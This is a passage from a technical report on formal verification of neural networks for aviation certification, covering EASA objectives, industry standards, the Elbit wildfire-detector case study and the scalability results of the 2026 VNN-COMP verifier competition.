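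| LM-13 | The trained network is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases, including adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the ODD; formal methods are "promising" |
| IMP-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties | Specific verification methods, "e.g. formal methods" |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The converted network is still stable and robust | Verification and test cases |

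EASA does not set a radius for any of these checks. The applicant defines the acceptable levels of stability and robustness, and the perturbations have to be representative of the ODD. A company that proved robustness within a radius of two brightness steps would also have to explain why two steps matter for its camera.

Under LM-13, EASA adds that formal methods "appear to be limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. This is a serious limitation for LM-12, which covers the whole ODD. A company with proofs around 1,000 test images has covered 1,000 small regions and still needs evidence about the rest of the ODD. EASA also suggests a more modest use, where engineers run a solver to find adversarial inputs and retrain the network on them. Airbus and Elbit already use verification in much this way, and it does not require any proof to succeed.

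The strongest wording is under IMP-06, where the use of specific verification methods, such as formal methods, "is expected to be necessary to comply with this objective". Formal methods are still one of several options, because EASA's introduction to the same step lists two others. The applicant can analyse the implementation, or run the converted network on the same test data and obtain the same results.

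*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers must use to meet EASA's objectives.

### From guidance to binding rules

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, names Issue 02 as its basis, so the objectives above are a reasonable guide to what the rules will contain. The work has two stages:

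- On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act.
- A second proposal will connect these specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. It had probably not appeared by September, because EASA (2026) did not include it among the recent publications listed in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. In that paper, EASA mentions "robustness testing" as part of the evidence for an AI system but does not mention formal methods.

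EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

Industry is writing its own standard alongside the regulator. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, has existed since 2019 and is drafting ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. The standard will describe how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In the outline that Cofer presented in 2023, developers show the absence of unintended behaviour in three ways:

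- Generalisation concerns inputs within the ODD that lie between the training examples.
- Stability concerns small disturbances around the training examples.
- Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the ODD.

The standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still listed ED-324 as under development, and no notice of publication appears to have followed.

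### ForMuLA: a regulator and a manufacturer try formal methods

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a joint project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which ended with a report in April 2023. The test case was an industrial convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

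The properties came from what engineers expect of such an estimate. Collins had already offered a version of the problem to the 2022 verifier competition, with three networks of different sizes. Ladner and colleagues list the ranges for that version:

| Property | What it requires | Range | Closest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The estimate changes little when some inputs change | 2 to 16 inputs, changed by 5% to 40% | LM-12 (stability) |
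| Monotonicity | The estimate moves in the expected direction when inputs shift | Shifts of 5% to 20% | LM-10 (requirements) |
| If-then | The estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges | Several widths | LM-10 (requirements) |

The robustness and monotonicity properties are local. Monotonicity concerns the direction in which the output changes, which robustness does not cover. For example, a bearing's estimated life should not increase as the signs of wear grow stronger, but even a very stable network could get this wrong.

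An if-then property has the form

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every input i, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d.

Like the ACAS Xu properties, it does not depend on a particular test case. It fits LM-10 well because it is closer to an ordinary written requirement than the other two are.

Some of the requirements were global, meaning that they should hold for all inputs. To make these manageable, the Collins team replaced each global property with a set of local ones, defined around the points in the test data (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*). The team then combined abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes bound propagation, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

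Replacing the global property with local ones makes the problem solvable, but proving every local property does not prove the global one, because inputs between the test points remain unchecked. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how much this approximation misses. The same gap between local proofs and the whole ODD limits applicants who use formal methods under LM-12.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key certification objectives, in particular those on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained network. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality, which a verifier cannot help with.

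EASA's summary does not include the number of queries that were proved, violated or undecided, so ForMuLA is weak evidence of how often a company could obtain such proofs, though it is good evidence that a regulator will consider them. EASA adds that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks and inputs with many dimensions, and the report deliberately recommends no particular tool. A bearing monitor with a limited set of sensor readings is also much easier to verify than a system that uses camera images.

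A larger EU research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), took up the results. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells verification software. EASA lists the project's three test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection of aircraft for damage. EASA expected the project to refine the means of compliance for LM-13 and several other objectives.

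### ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, the most specific document is ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to select, apply and manage these methods, and it distinguishes four kinds of property:

- Stability means that the output stays the same over a range of inputs.
- Sensitivity describes how much the output varies over such a range.
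- Relevance describes how much each input contributes to the output, so that an expert can judge whether the network relies on the right ones.
- Reachability concerns the states that a system controlled by the network can enter.

The first two match the two common forms of local robustness, one for classifiers and one for networks that output a quantity. The standard is useful to a company that has already decided to use formal methods, but it is voluntary, so it does not require other companies to start using them.

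The EU AI Act, by contrast, is law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which can be achieved through measures such as backup systems. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article does not mention formal verification. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer defined in advance. A probabilistic threshold allows some failures, so statistical testing suits this requirement better than a proof about every input.

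Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only partly to the industries that have tried verifiers. For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act mostly takes effect through each sector's own rules, and EASA is using NPA 2025-07 to bring the Act's requirements into aviation. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt, so the Act gives defence companies no reason to use verifiers on them.

The details depend on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for the requirements to apply to most high-risk uses, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were behind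 schedule. Until a harmonised standard defines "an appropriate level" of robustness, a developer has to justify its own interpretation.

### Whether any rule requires a formal proof

People who promote verification sometimes argue that regulation will make it unavoidable. The documents do not support that claim in its general form:

| Document | Legal weight | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
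| EASA's Issue 02 | Guidance, and the basis for coming rules | Mentioned as promising for robustness; one expected method for checking a converted network |
| ED-216, the formal methods supplement | Recognised standard for conventional software | Accepted as evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Described in detail for those who choose it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law for high-risk systems | Not mentioned |

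Testing can satisfy a good part of what EASA asks for. LM-10 explicitly calls for tests. For performance, the applicant has to cover every pair of ODD parameter settings, such as fog with low sun, but not every combination of settings across all parameters. With ten parameters of five settings each, there are almost ten million combinations but only 1,125 pairs, and a single test covers 45 of those pairs.

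Tests also provide the most practical evidence of generalisation. Objective LM-04 asks for a limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error in service. EASA gives a classical formula for this limit, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

gap < √((d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training examples and d measures how complex the family of possible networks is. For d = 100,000 and n = 1,000,000, the limit is about 0.55, so the true error rate could be up to 55 percentage points above the measured one. This makes the limit useless as a guarantee. EASA accepts that such limits are often too large for neural networks and points to a large, separate test set instead. By a standard statistical inequality, with 10,000 independent test cases there is less than a 0.1% chance that the true error rate differs from the measured one by more than two percentage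 points.

That describes average performance on inputs like those in the test set. A rare input could still make the network fail badly, and how much this matters depends on the consequences. Aviation grades software and hardware by development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Cofer proposed two ways to start using neural networks within this system.

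For level D, where a failure has only minor effects, a company could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, without having to show the absence of unintended behaviour. For a simple network with a few well-defined sensor inputs, Cofer considered approval possible even at level A if the company justified the absence of unintended behaviour. It could do so with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data.

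Dense testing can amount to a proof if a network has few inputs. If it has three, and the system rounds each to one of 200 values, there are eight million possible combinations, and a computer can test them all. Five inputs give 320 billion combinations, and an image gives far too many to test. Cofer concluded that complex networks, such as those for vision, could not yet meet the objectives for high assurance levels by any of these methods.

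Formal proof is therefore most valuable to an applicant in the fairly narrow set of cases where a failure would be serious, there are too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, and the network is small enough to verify. The Collins bearing monitor has a suitable network, but its use is less critical. Boeing's landing assistant, with its eight inputs and two small hidden layers, comes closer to meeting all three conditions.

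### Tool qualification

A company that submits a proof also has to show that the regulator can trust the program that produced it. In aviation this is called tool qualification. It applies when a tool replaces or reduces a check that people would otherwise carry out, and nobody verifies the tool's output in another way. EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools in its 2026 conference paper. It writes that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, and that for the others the qualification effort should match the risk.

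Under this principle, a company can use a verifier's counterexamples without qualifying the tool, because they are easy to confirm. But if the company cites a "proved" result as a reason to do less testing, it must qualify the verifier, because a fault in the tool could leave a dangerous error undetected.

DO-330, the standard for qualifying tools, has five levels. A verification tool usually falls under one of the two least demanding levels, because it can fail to detect an error but cannot insert one into the aircraft's software. The company still has to define what the tool should do in its project and show that the tool does it. The formal methods supplement also requires the method to be sound.

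Current verifiers would be hard to qualify because researchers build most of them and change them often, while qualification covers a particular version for a particular use. Qualification is meant to guard against faults like the bugs that Zhou and colleagues found in three leading verifiers. A company could avoid qualifying the whole verifier if the verifier produced a proof certificate that a much simpler, qualified program could check.

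The duty extends to training tools. Under objective LM-03, the applicant should document how much its safety case relies on the training environment and qualify that environment accordingly. A company that thoroughly verifies the finished network has less reason to rely on the software that trained it, so a trusted verifier could be worth its cost even where no rule requires a proof.

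## Turning a product requirement into a property a verifier accepts

EASA lets applicants define which disturbances a network must withstand. Engineers think of these disturbances as fog, a slightly imperfect lens or a weak signal, but a verifier accepts only numerical ranges for the inputs and a condition on the output. If engineers translate the disturbances incorrectly, a proof can be correct without showing that the network withstands them.

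### What a pixel radius lets in and leaves out

The standard perturbation set, in which every pixel may change by up to ε, describes independent noise in each pixel, which few product requirements are about. Suppose the light fades and every pixel of a photograph gets darker by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. A set with ε = 0.3 contains the darker photograph, but it also contains images in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions. Two pixels that differed by 0.6 can then become identical, and most objects disappear into uniform grey. No network could still recognise these objects, and no customer would require it to. Reducing ε to two brightness steps excludes these images, but it also excludes the darker photograph.

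Ghalan and colleagues likewise point out that, for their steering networks, a set large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could form. They consider disturbance modelling, rather than the solvers, the main limit on formal methods in automated driving.

Blur fits the standard form even less well, because each blurred pixel is a mixture of its neighbours. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) describes an earlier method that expressed blur in that form by finding the darkest and brightest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and letting the pixel vary freely between them. Even with the smallest neighbourhood, 3 × 3 pixels, the method proved robustness for at most 30% of the images on small classifiers, and in the worst case for none.

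### Physical changes as extra layers

A better approach is to describe the change by a function g that turns a few physical parameters p into an image. The verifier then works on the combined function f(g(p)). If g uses only operations that the verifier supports, f(g(p)) is a slightly longer network whose inputs are the parameters, and the verifier needs no modification.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, worked this out for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. For a brightness change b and a contrast change c, each pixel x becomes

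min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1).

Changing the contrast by c and the brightness by b turns a pixel value x into v = (1 + c)x + b. Clipping then keeps v between black (0) and white (1). The clipped value equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), so ordinary network layers can compute it. A query about a CIFAR-10 photograph then has two inputs, c and b, instead of 3,072 pixel values. Mohapatra and colleagues proved robustness over ranges 100 to 1,000 times larger than they could by converting the same changes into a pixel radius.

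Some changes can be checked without a verifier because a computer can try every case. For example, an image can shift by only a limited number of whole pixels. A rotation angle, however, can take any value in a range. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a network that passes at 30° and at 30.00009° may still fail somewhere in between.

Blur also fits this scheme. A simple diagonal motion blur replaces each pixel by the average of itself and two diagonal neighbours. Brückner and Lomuscio introduce a strength z between 0 and 1, and give the pixel itself the weight 1 − 2z/3 and each neighbour z/3. The weights always add up to 1, so the overall brightness stays the same. Since the photograph is fixed, the result is a straight line between two images:

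g(z) = x₀ + z · d,

where x₀ is the original and d is the difference between the fully blurred photograph and the original. On networks where the earlier method proved nothing, this one proved most of the properties for small blurs, and some for large ones.

The haze formula in *DeepCert* (2021) also follows a straight line, mixing each pixel with a fixed fog colour. Ghalan and colleagues do the same when they blend clear and degraded images. Straight lines are convenient for verifiers, but an equal blend of a day image and a night image may not look like dusk.

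The condition on the output needs the same care. Ghalan and colleagues started from the requirement that the car stay in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side. At speed v, a constant steering error Δ held for T seconds moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about

v²T²Δ / (2L).

The team fitted T to simulated drives in which the car began to leave its lane, which gave 1.85 seconds. At 20 miles per hour, a steering error of about 0.84° uses up the 0.668 metres in that time. The team required the average steering deviation along the road to stay within this limit. An earlier version of the property limited the deviation on the worst single image instead, and rejected networks that drove well.

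### Elbit's wildfire detector

The veriFIRE project is a complete example of this translation for an industrial network. Elbit's system searches infrared images from an aircraft for new fires. One network finds suspicious regions. For each region, a second network compares two aligned crops of 25 × 25 pixels, one from an earlier frame and one from the current frame, and returns a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The team verified the second network, which has 92,481 parameters. It is unclear whether the system is in use, because Refaeli and colleagues write in one place that Elbit is considering it for its aircraft and in another that the networks are already in operational use.

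Nobody can define mathematically what a fire looks like against every landscape, so the team adds an artificial fire signal to recordings from fire-free flights. It produces its training data the same way. Because the team controls the signal, it can specify exactly how the signal changes.

One requirement is that a stronger fire should not make the detector less confident. Let b₁ and b₂ be the earlier and current background, t the pattern of the fire and α its strength. The input is then

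x(α) = (b₁, b₂ + αt),

and the property is

for every α between 1 and 2: f(x(α)) ≥ f(x(1)).

To encode the property, the team placed a linear layer before the detector. The layer's only input is α, a single number that replaces 1,250 pixel values. Its weights are the fire pattern and its constant term is the background, so it outputs the complete pair of crops. The right-hand side of the property is a constant, which the team computed in advance by running the network once.

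This version is weaker than the requirement because it compares each strength only with the original one. A score that rises until α = 1.5 and then falls part of the way back still satisfies it. But it is very strict near α = 1, where both sides are equal, so even a tiny dip just above that violates it.

The other requirement concerns the sensor. An early fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over a patch of about 5 × 5 pixels. Manufacturing tolerances make this blur differ slightly from one sensor to the next. The manufacturer supplies a function ψ(x, y, σ) that computes the patch from the fire's position within the central pixel and a blur parameter σ. With E for the step that inserts the patch into the background, and I for the fire's intensity, the property is

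for every permitted x, y, σ and I: f(E(I · ψ(x, y, σ))) ≥ τ.

The limits in this formula come from the product. The position ranges over the whole central pixel, from −0.5 to 0.5 in each direction. Elbit adjusted τ until the detector's false alarm rate on fire-free recordings was acceptable. It set the lowest intensity to a level that the detector still classified correctly in random tests, and took the highest from the sensor's limits. The intensity range therefore starts close to the weakest signal the detector can handle, so some failures there would not be surprising. The ranges for σ and I are confidential.

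The team ran both kinds of query with α,β-CROWN:

| | Stronger fire | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Varying inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56.39%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Violated | 877 (43.61%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |
| Average time if proved | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time if violated | 212 s | 43.5 s |
| Hardware per query | one CPU | one GPU |

All 2,011 queries about stronger fires finished within five minutes. The 877 violations are not necessarily missed fires, because a score can dip slightly and stay well above τ. Refaeli and colleagues do not report how large the dips were. A violation of the blur property is more serious, because the score falls below τ and the system misses a fire it should detect.

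Each blur query had a four-hour limit, and most reached it. The description of the experiment gives 1,698 blur queries, but the results add up to 2,011. The reported average time of 2,188 seconds is correct only if there were 2,011 queries and each timeout counts as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as four hours gives an average of about 3.1 hours and a total of about 6,200 GPU-hours. A company that planned from the published average would underestimate the GPU time it needs by a factor of five.

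### When the model of the physics is itself a network

The manufacturer's blur function is a nonlinear simulation that verifiers can't process, so the team trained a second, smaller network B, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate it, and placed B in front of the detector. The 548 proofs are about this imitation, and they apply to the real sensor only if B is accurate for every permitted combination of position, blur and intensity.

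Refaeli and colleagues checked B on examples held out of training and found its errors below the sensor's noise floor. This is good evidence, but it comes from sampling, which verification was supposed to improve on. The comparison with sensor noise is also less conclusive than it seems, because the blur property does not vary the noise, and so the proof does not show that the detector tolerates an extra error of that size.

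Elbit's published check compares patches of pixels. Comparing the detector's scores for the real and imitated patches as well would test directly whether the differences affect the detector. The experience of Ghalan and colleagues suggests adding this check. They first tried a standard physical formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well (it explained about 85% of the variation in the road area). But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula.

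A proof could also allow for the error. If engineers knew that B is never wrong by more than η in any pixel, they could ask the verifier to show that

for every permitted p and every e with |eⱼ| ≤ η: f(E(B(p) + e)) ≥ τ,

where p stands for the four parameters and e for the errors in the 25 pixels of the patch. Such a proof would hold for the manufacturer's function too. It would add 25 inputs to queries that already time out, and somebody would first have to establish η over the whole range. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the blur network in future work.

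This problem affects the violations much less. An engineer can put a counterexample's parameters into the manufacturer's original function, insert the resulting patch and run the detector once. If the score is still below τ, the failure does not depend on B.

Some disturbances have no usable formula. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained generative networks to learn changes such as fog from pairs of images, then verified classifiers on everything a generator could produce within a limit δ. They acknowledge that such a guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that a counterexample is still useful because it reveals either a weakness in the classifier or a region where the generator needs more training. A successful proof still covers a large class of images.

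The limit δ has no physical unit, though. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues proved robustness to fog for 84 images at δ = 0.1 and for 11 at δ = 0.5, but an engineer can't tell how thick the fog is at either value of δ. Elbit's σ comes from the sensor's manufacturer, so it can appear in a product specification.

### From metres to vectors

Even when the physics is simple, the numbers in a requirement differ from those a network receives, because developers usually rescale inputs to similar ranges before training, and they turn categories into numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between requirement and query the embedding gap. In one of their examples, a network takes 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". A verifier typically receives the whole range from 0 to 1, so it may return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

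An early ACAS Xu property, in a file that many researchers have used, shows the gap between a requirement and the property given to a verifier. The engineers required a score below 1,500 for "clear of conflict". Multiplying the network's raw output by about 373.9 and adding about 7.5 gives that score, so the condition in the file is a raw output below about 3.99. An expert in collision avoidance could not review that number without knowing the conversion.

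VNN-LIB files are hard to read for other reasons too. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The writer also has to negate the requirement by hand, because the file describes a counterexample. VNN-LIB 2.0 addresses some of these problems, but specification languages go further by letting engineers write the requirement in their own units and generating the verifier's files automatically.

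Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, demonstrate this with a network that keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 metres to either side of its centre line, and the position sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres, so a car on the road can receive readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The network reads the current and previous positions, rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres into the range 0 to 1, and returns a change in velocity y. Vehicle converts the requirement as follows, with x₀ and x₁ for the rescaled current and previous readings:

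| | In the engineer's specification | In the network's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Range of both readings | −3.25 to 3.25 metres | 0.09375 to 0.90625 |
| Required result | y + 2 · current − previous lies between −1.25 and 1.25 | y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ lies between 2.75 and 5.25 |

Vehicle then writes two queries for Marabou, one for each way of leaving the permitted interval. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle can also pass a proved property to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The team used Agda to prove that the car never leaves the road as long as the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor stays within its tolerance.

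CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA-List, writes parts of the specification into the network file as additional operations (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*). This automates the technique used in Elbit's extra layer. It also allows properties about several networks, such as a requirement that a compressed network stay close to the original. CAISAR can send one specification to nine verification tools, and companies have used it on cases that are not public.

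The additional operations can make verification harder, even though the mathematical question stays the same. Alberti and colleagues ran ten ACAS Xu properties in rescaled and original units. The verifier PyRAT decided six of them in rescaled units and only two in original units, and timed out on the rest. In original units, nnenum crashed on three properties because of a known bug in how it reads network files. Also in original units, Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples for four properties that hold, and it did so for one of them in rescaled units too. Comparing the tools exposed the error, but anyone using only that version would have looked for faults in a correct network.

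Both languages help most when the conversion is simple arithmetic. Vehicle accepts only linear conditions, because Marabou has the same limit. Daggitt and colleagues add that Vehicle isn't easy to apply to computer vision. Elbit's monotonicity query could have been written in a specification language, but the language would not have supplied a model of the sensor's blur.

### Local proofs and the operational design domain

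Elbit's proofs all start from recorded backgrounds, but the aircraft will fly over other landscapes. None of the proofs covers a background that differs from every recorded one, even by a single pixel. Each proof about a stronger fire covers one line segment in a 1,250-dimensional space. Like any set of local proofs, these leave most of the operational design domain unexamined, although EASA's stability objective covers all of it.

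Writing the property is difficult partly because the relevant inputs are hard to define. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a network needs to behave correctly only on inputs it could receive in operation, which are a small part of all possible inputs. For images, nobody has a precise mathematical description of these inputs, so researchers approximate them with small regions around the examples in a data set. The quality of the data limits the quality of the approximation.

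One reply is that local proofs cover the gaps between tests in the direction that matters. Ghalan and colleagues offer some evidence for this from a network trained only on clear images and examined on a simulated city road. Its average steering deviation was 69% of the permitted limit in full fog and 37% in full low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both. At intermediate strengths, the deviation reached 101% of the limit in fog and 187% in low sun. However, the car left its lane in both conditions at full strength, where the calculated deviation was acceptable. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures calculated there remain unconfirmed.

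Another reply is to combine proofs with statistics. If Elbit's backgrounds were a random sample of those the aircraft will encounter, then with 56.39% of 2,011 queries proved, the share for all backgrounds would lie between about 54% and 59%, with 95% confidence. Each proof would cover every fire strength in the range, and the sampling would account for the variation in backgrounds. However, frames from the same flight probably resemble each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger, and the estimate would not apply to flights over new kinds of terrain.

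Engineers can also make each proof cover more inputs, for example by allowing some noise in every pixel on top of the physical change, but the verifier may then prove fewer queries. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), the verifier proved between 156 and 185 queries for fixed patterns of motion blur, depending on the angle of the blur. It proved between 53 and 126 when a broader family of blurs was combined with independent noise.

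A wider property can also demand more than the product needs. On the same city road, Ghalan and colleagues could not prove that a network trained on all conditions was safe in fog or at night, although it had passed every drive in both. Their property let the strength of the fog vary independently at each of 133 positions, and the verifier found a pattern that pushed the steering too far. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to form the pattern that is worst for the steering.

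The objection mostly doesn't apply to networks with few inputs. Vehicle's car controller takes two numbers as input, and its property covers every pair of readings the car can receive while on the road. The ACAS Xu properties and the if-then requirements for the Collins bearing monitor also cover whole ranges of physical situations. However, Daggitt and colleagues describe their car as a toy scenario, and real controllers must do more than keep a car on a straight road.

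This option isn't available for networks that take images as input, and results from one part of an operational design domain may not hold in another. Ghalan and colleagues used the same procedure on a highway and on the city road, which has tighter bends. For the networks trained on all conditions, they proved the property in fog, at night and in low sun on the highway, but only in low sun on the city road. Neither network size nor image resolution explained the difference, so they attribute it to the road. A manufacturer using such proofs as evidence would have to repeat them for each type of road in the specification, and show separately that its recorded positions represent that type.

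## How large a network and how wide a property verifiers can handle

Even a well-chosen property is useful only if a verifier can decide it in an acceptable time. Elbit's wildfire detector has fewer than 100,000 parameters (the numbers set during training), and its blur property varies only four inputs, yet 62% of the queries reached a four-hour time limit. By contrast, verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters in under ten seconds. Most of this difference comes from the size and structure of the network, how many inputs vary, and how widely they vary.

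### Results from the 2026 competition

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, whose regular track in 2026 had 3,373 queries on 467 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the queries, or 94%. Vibecheck, an AI-written verifier, decided 3,108, and PyRAT came third in the ranking with 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier that never splits a query into cases, decided 1,551.

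A company should not expect 94% on its own network. Almost a third of the queries are on small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided all of those. But other benchmarks (sets of related queries) are harder than a normal test set because their designers removed easy cases, such as every CIFAR-100 image that the basic CROWN method could verify.

These benchmarks show how weakly the results follow the number of parameters:

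| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
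| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 queries in the whole track. Of these, 190 come from five benchmarks for image classifiers in which hundreds or thousands of pixel values vary. The vision transformers alone account for 77, and VGG16 for none.

The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer queries as proved, typically in about a second each. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every query with a known counterexample, so these results cannot show whether ACT's answers are right.

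### Why the parameter count misleads

Branch and bound splits on unstable neurons, and the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how many of these it has. Most of VGG16's parameters are in one layer that connects 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons. This layer has about 103 million weights but gives the verifier at most 4,096 neurons to split. The network's first layer has only 1,792 parameters, but it applies them at every position in the image and so produces about 3.2 million neuron values.

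The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites the network in an existing query so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the query harder to verify. In the lattice networks, by contrast, many of the weights are zero, so the 67 million parameters of the largest one overstate its complexity.

Good tools can also fail on small networks. One benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated drone, and Ladner and colleagues list its network as having 275 parameters. The property is true in 68 of the benchmark's 80 queries. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68. PyRAT proved none of them, although it proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16. The time limit was only about 27 seconds per query, so PyRAT might have proved some of them with more time.

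Transformers are hard to verify because they use softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions, and multiply values that both depend on the input. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but these operations remain curved, so the verifier may have to divide the same range repeatedly. To make the competition's two transformers manageable, their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

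Memory use does not follow the parameter count either. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured what takes up GPU memory when α,β-CROWN runs branch and bound. α-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for the neurons, with separate copies for each case it processes in parallel. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 megabytes of weights and needed about 1,020 megabytes of memory. Yet they computed CROWN bounds for a network with more than a billion weights on a single GPU, using 27 gigabytes. That network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use without trying to prove a useful property.

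The number of neurons is a better guide, at least for exact methods. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a network with seven inputs and 75 hidden neurons that detects failed mooring lines on offshore platforms for the energy company Technip Energies. PyRAT converted the whole network into a mixed-integer program and proved all four safety properties in about six seconds, compared with about 95 seconds for the fastest branch-and-bound method. This exact method decided only 36 of 186 queries on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons each, and timed out on every query for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

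### How many inputs vary

Each additional input that varies loosens the bounds. In the CROWN formula for a pixel radius ε, the verifier subtracts ε|aᵢ| from the margin for every varying input i. It subtracts one such term if a single value of a VGG16 image varies, and 150,528 terms if all of them do.

This probably explains the results for VGG16. The 18 queries change anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and α,β-CROWN proved 15 in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the limit of about 1,200. Ladner and colleagues do not state how many pixels each query changes, but this pattern would appear if a few of them changed many pixels. A claim that verifiers "can handle VGG16" therefore needs to include how much of the image may change.

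The number of inputs also determines which way of splitting works. Lemesle and colleagues compared two ways on the same computer, with these numbers of queries decided:

| Method in PyRAT | ACAS Xu (5 inputs, 186 queries) | CIFAR-100 (3,072 inputs, 100 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 55 | 20 |
| Splitting the input range | 185 | 20 |
| Splitting on ReLU neurons | 125 | 44 |

Cutting the input range into smaller boxes works well with five inputs, because each box soon becomes easy to verify, but with 3,072 inputs the same method ran for more than two hours and decided nothing beyond what PyRAT had already decided without splitting. A company that can describe a disturbance with a few physical parameters, as in the brightness and blur queries discussed earlier, can therefore gain more from doing so than from a faster verifier, although Elbit's blur queries show that this is not always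 enough.

### How wide the range is

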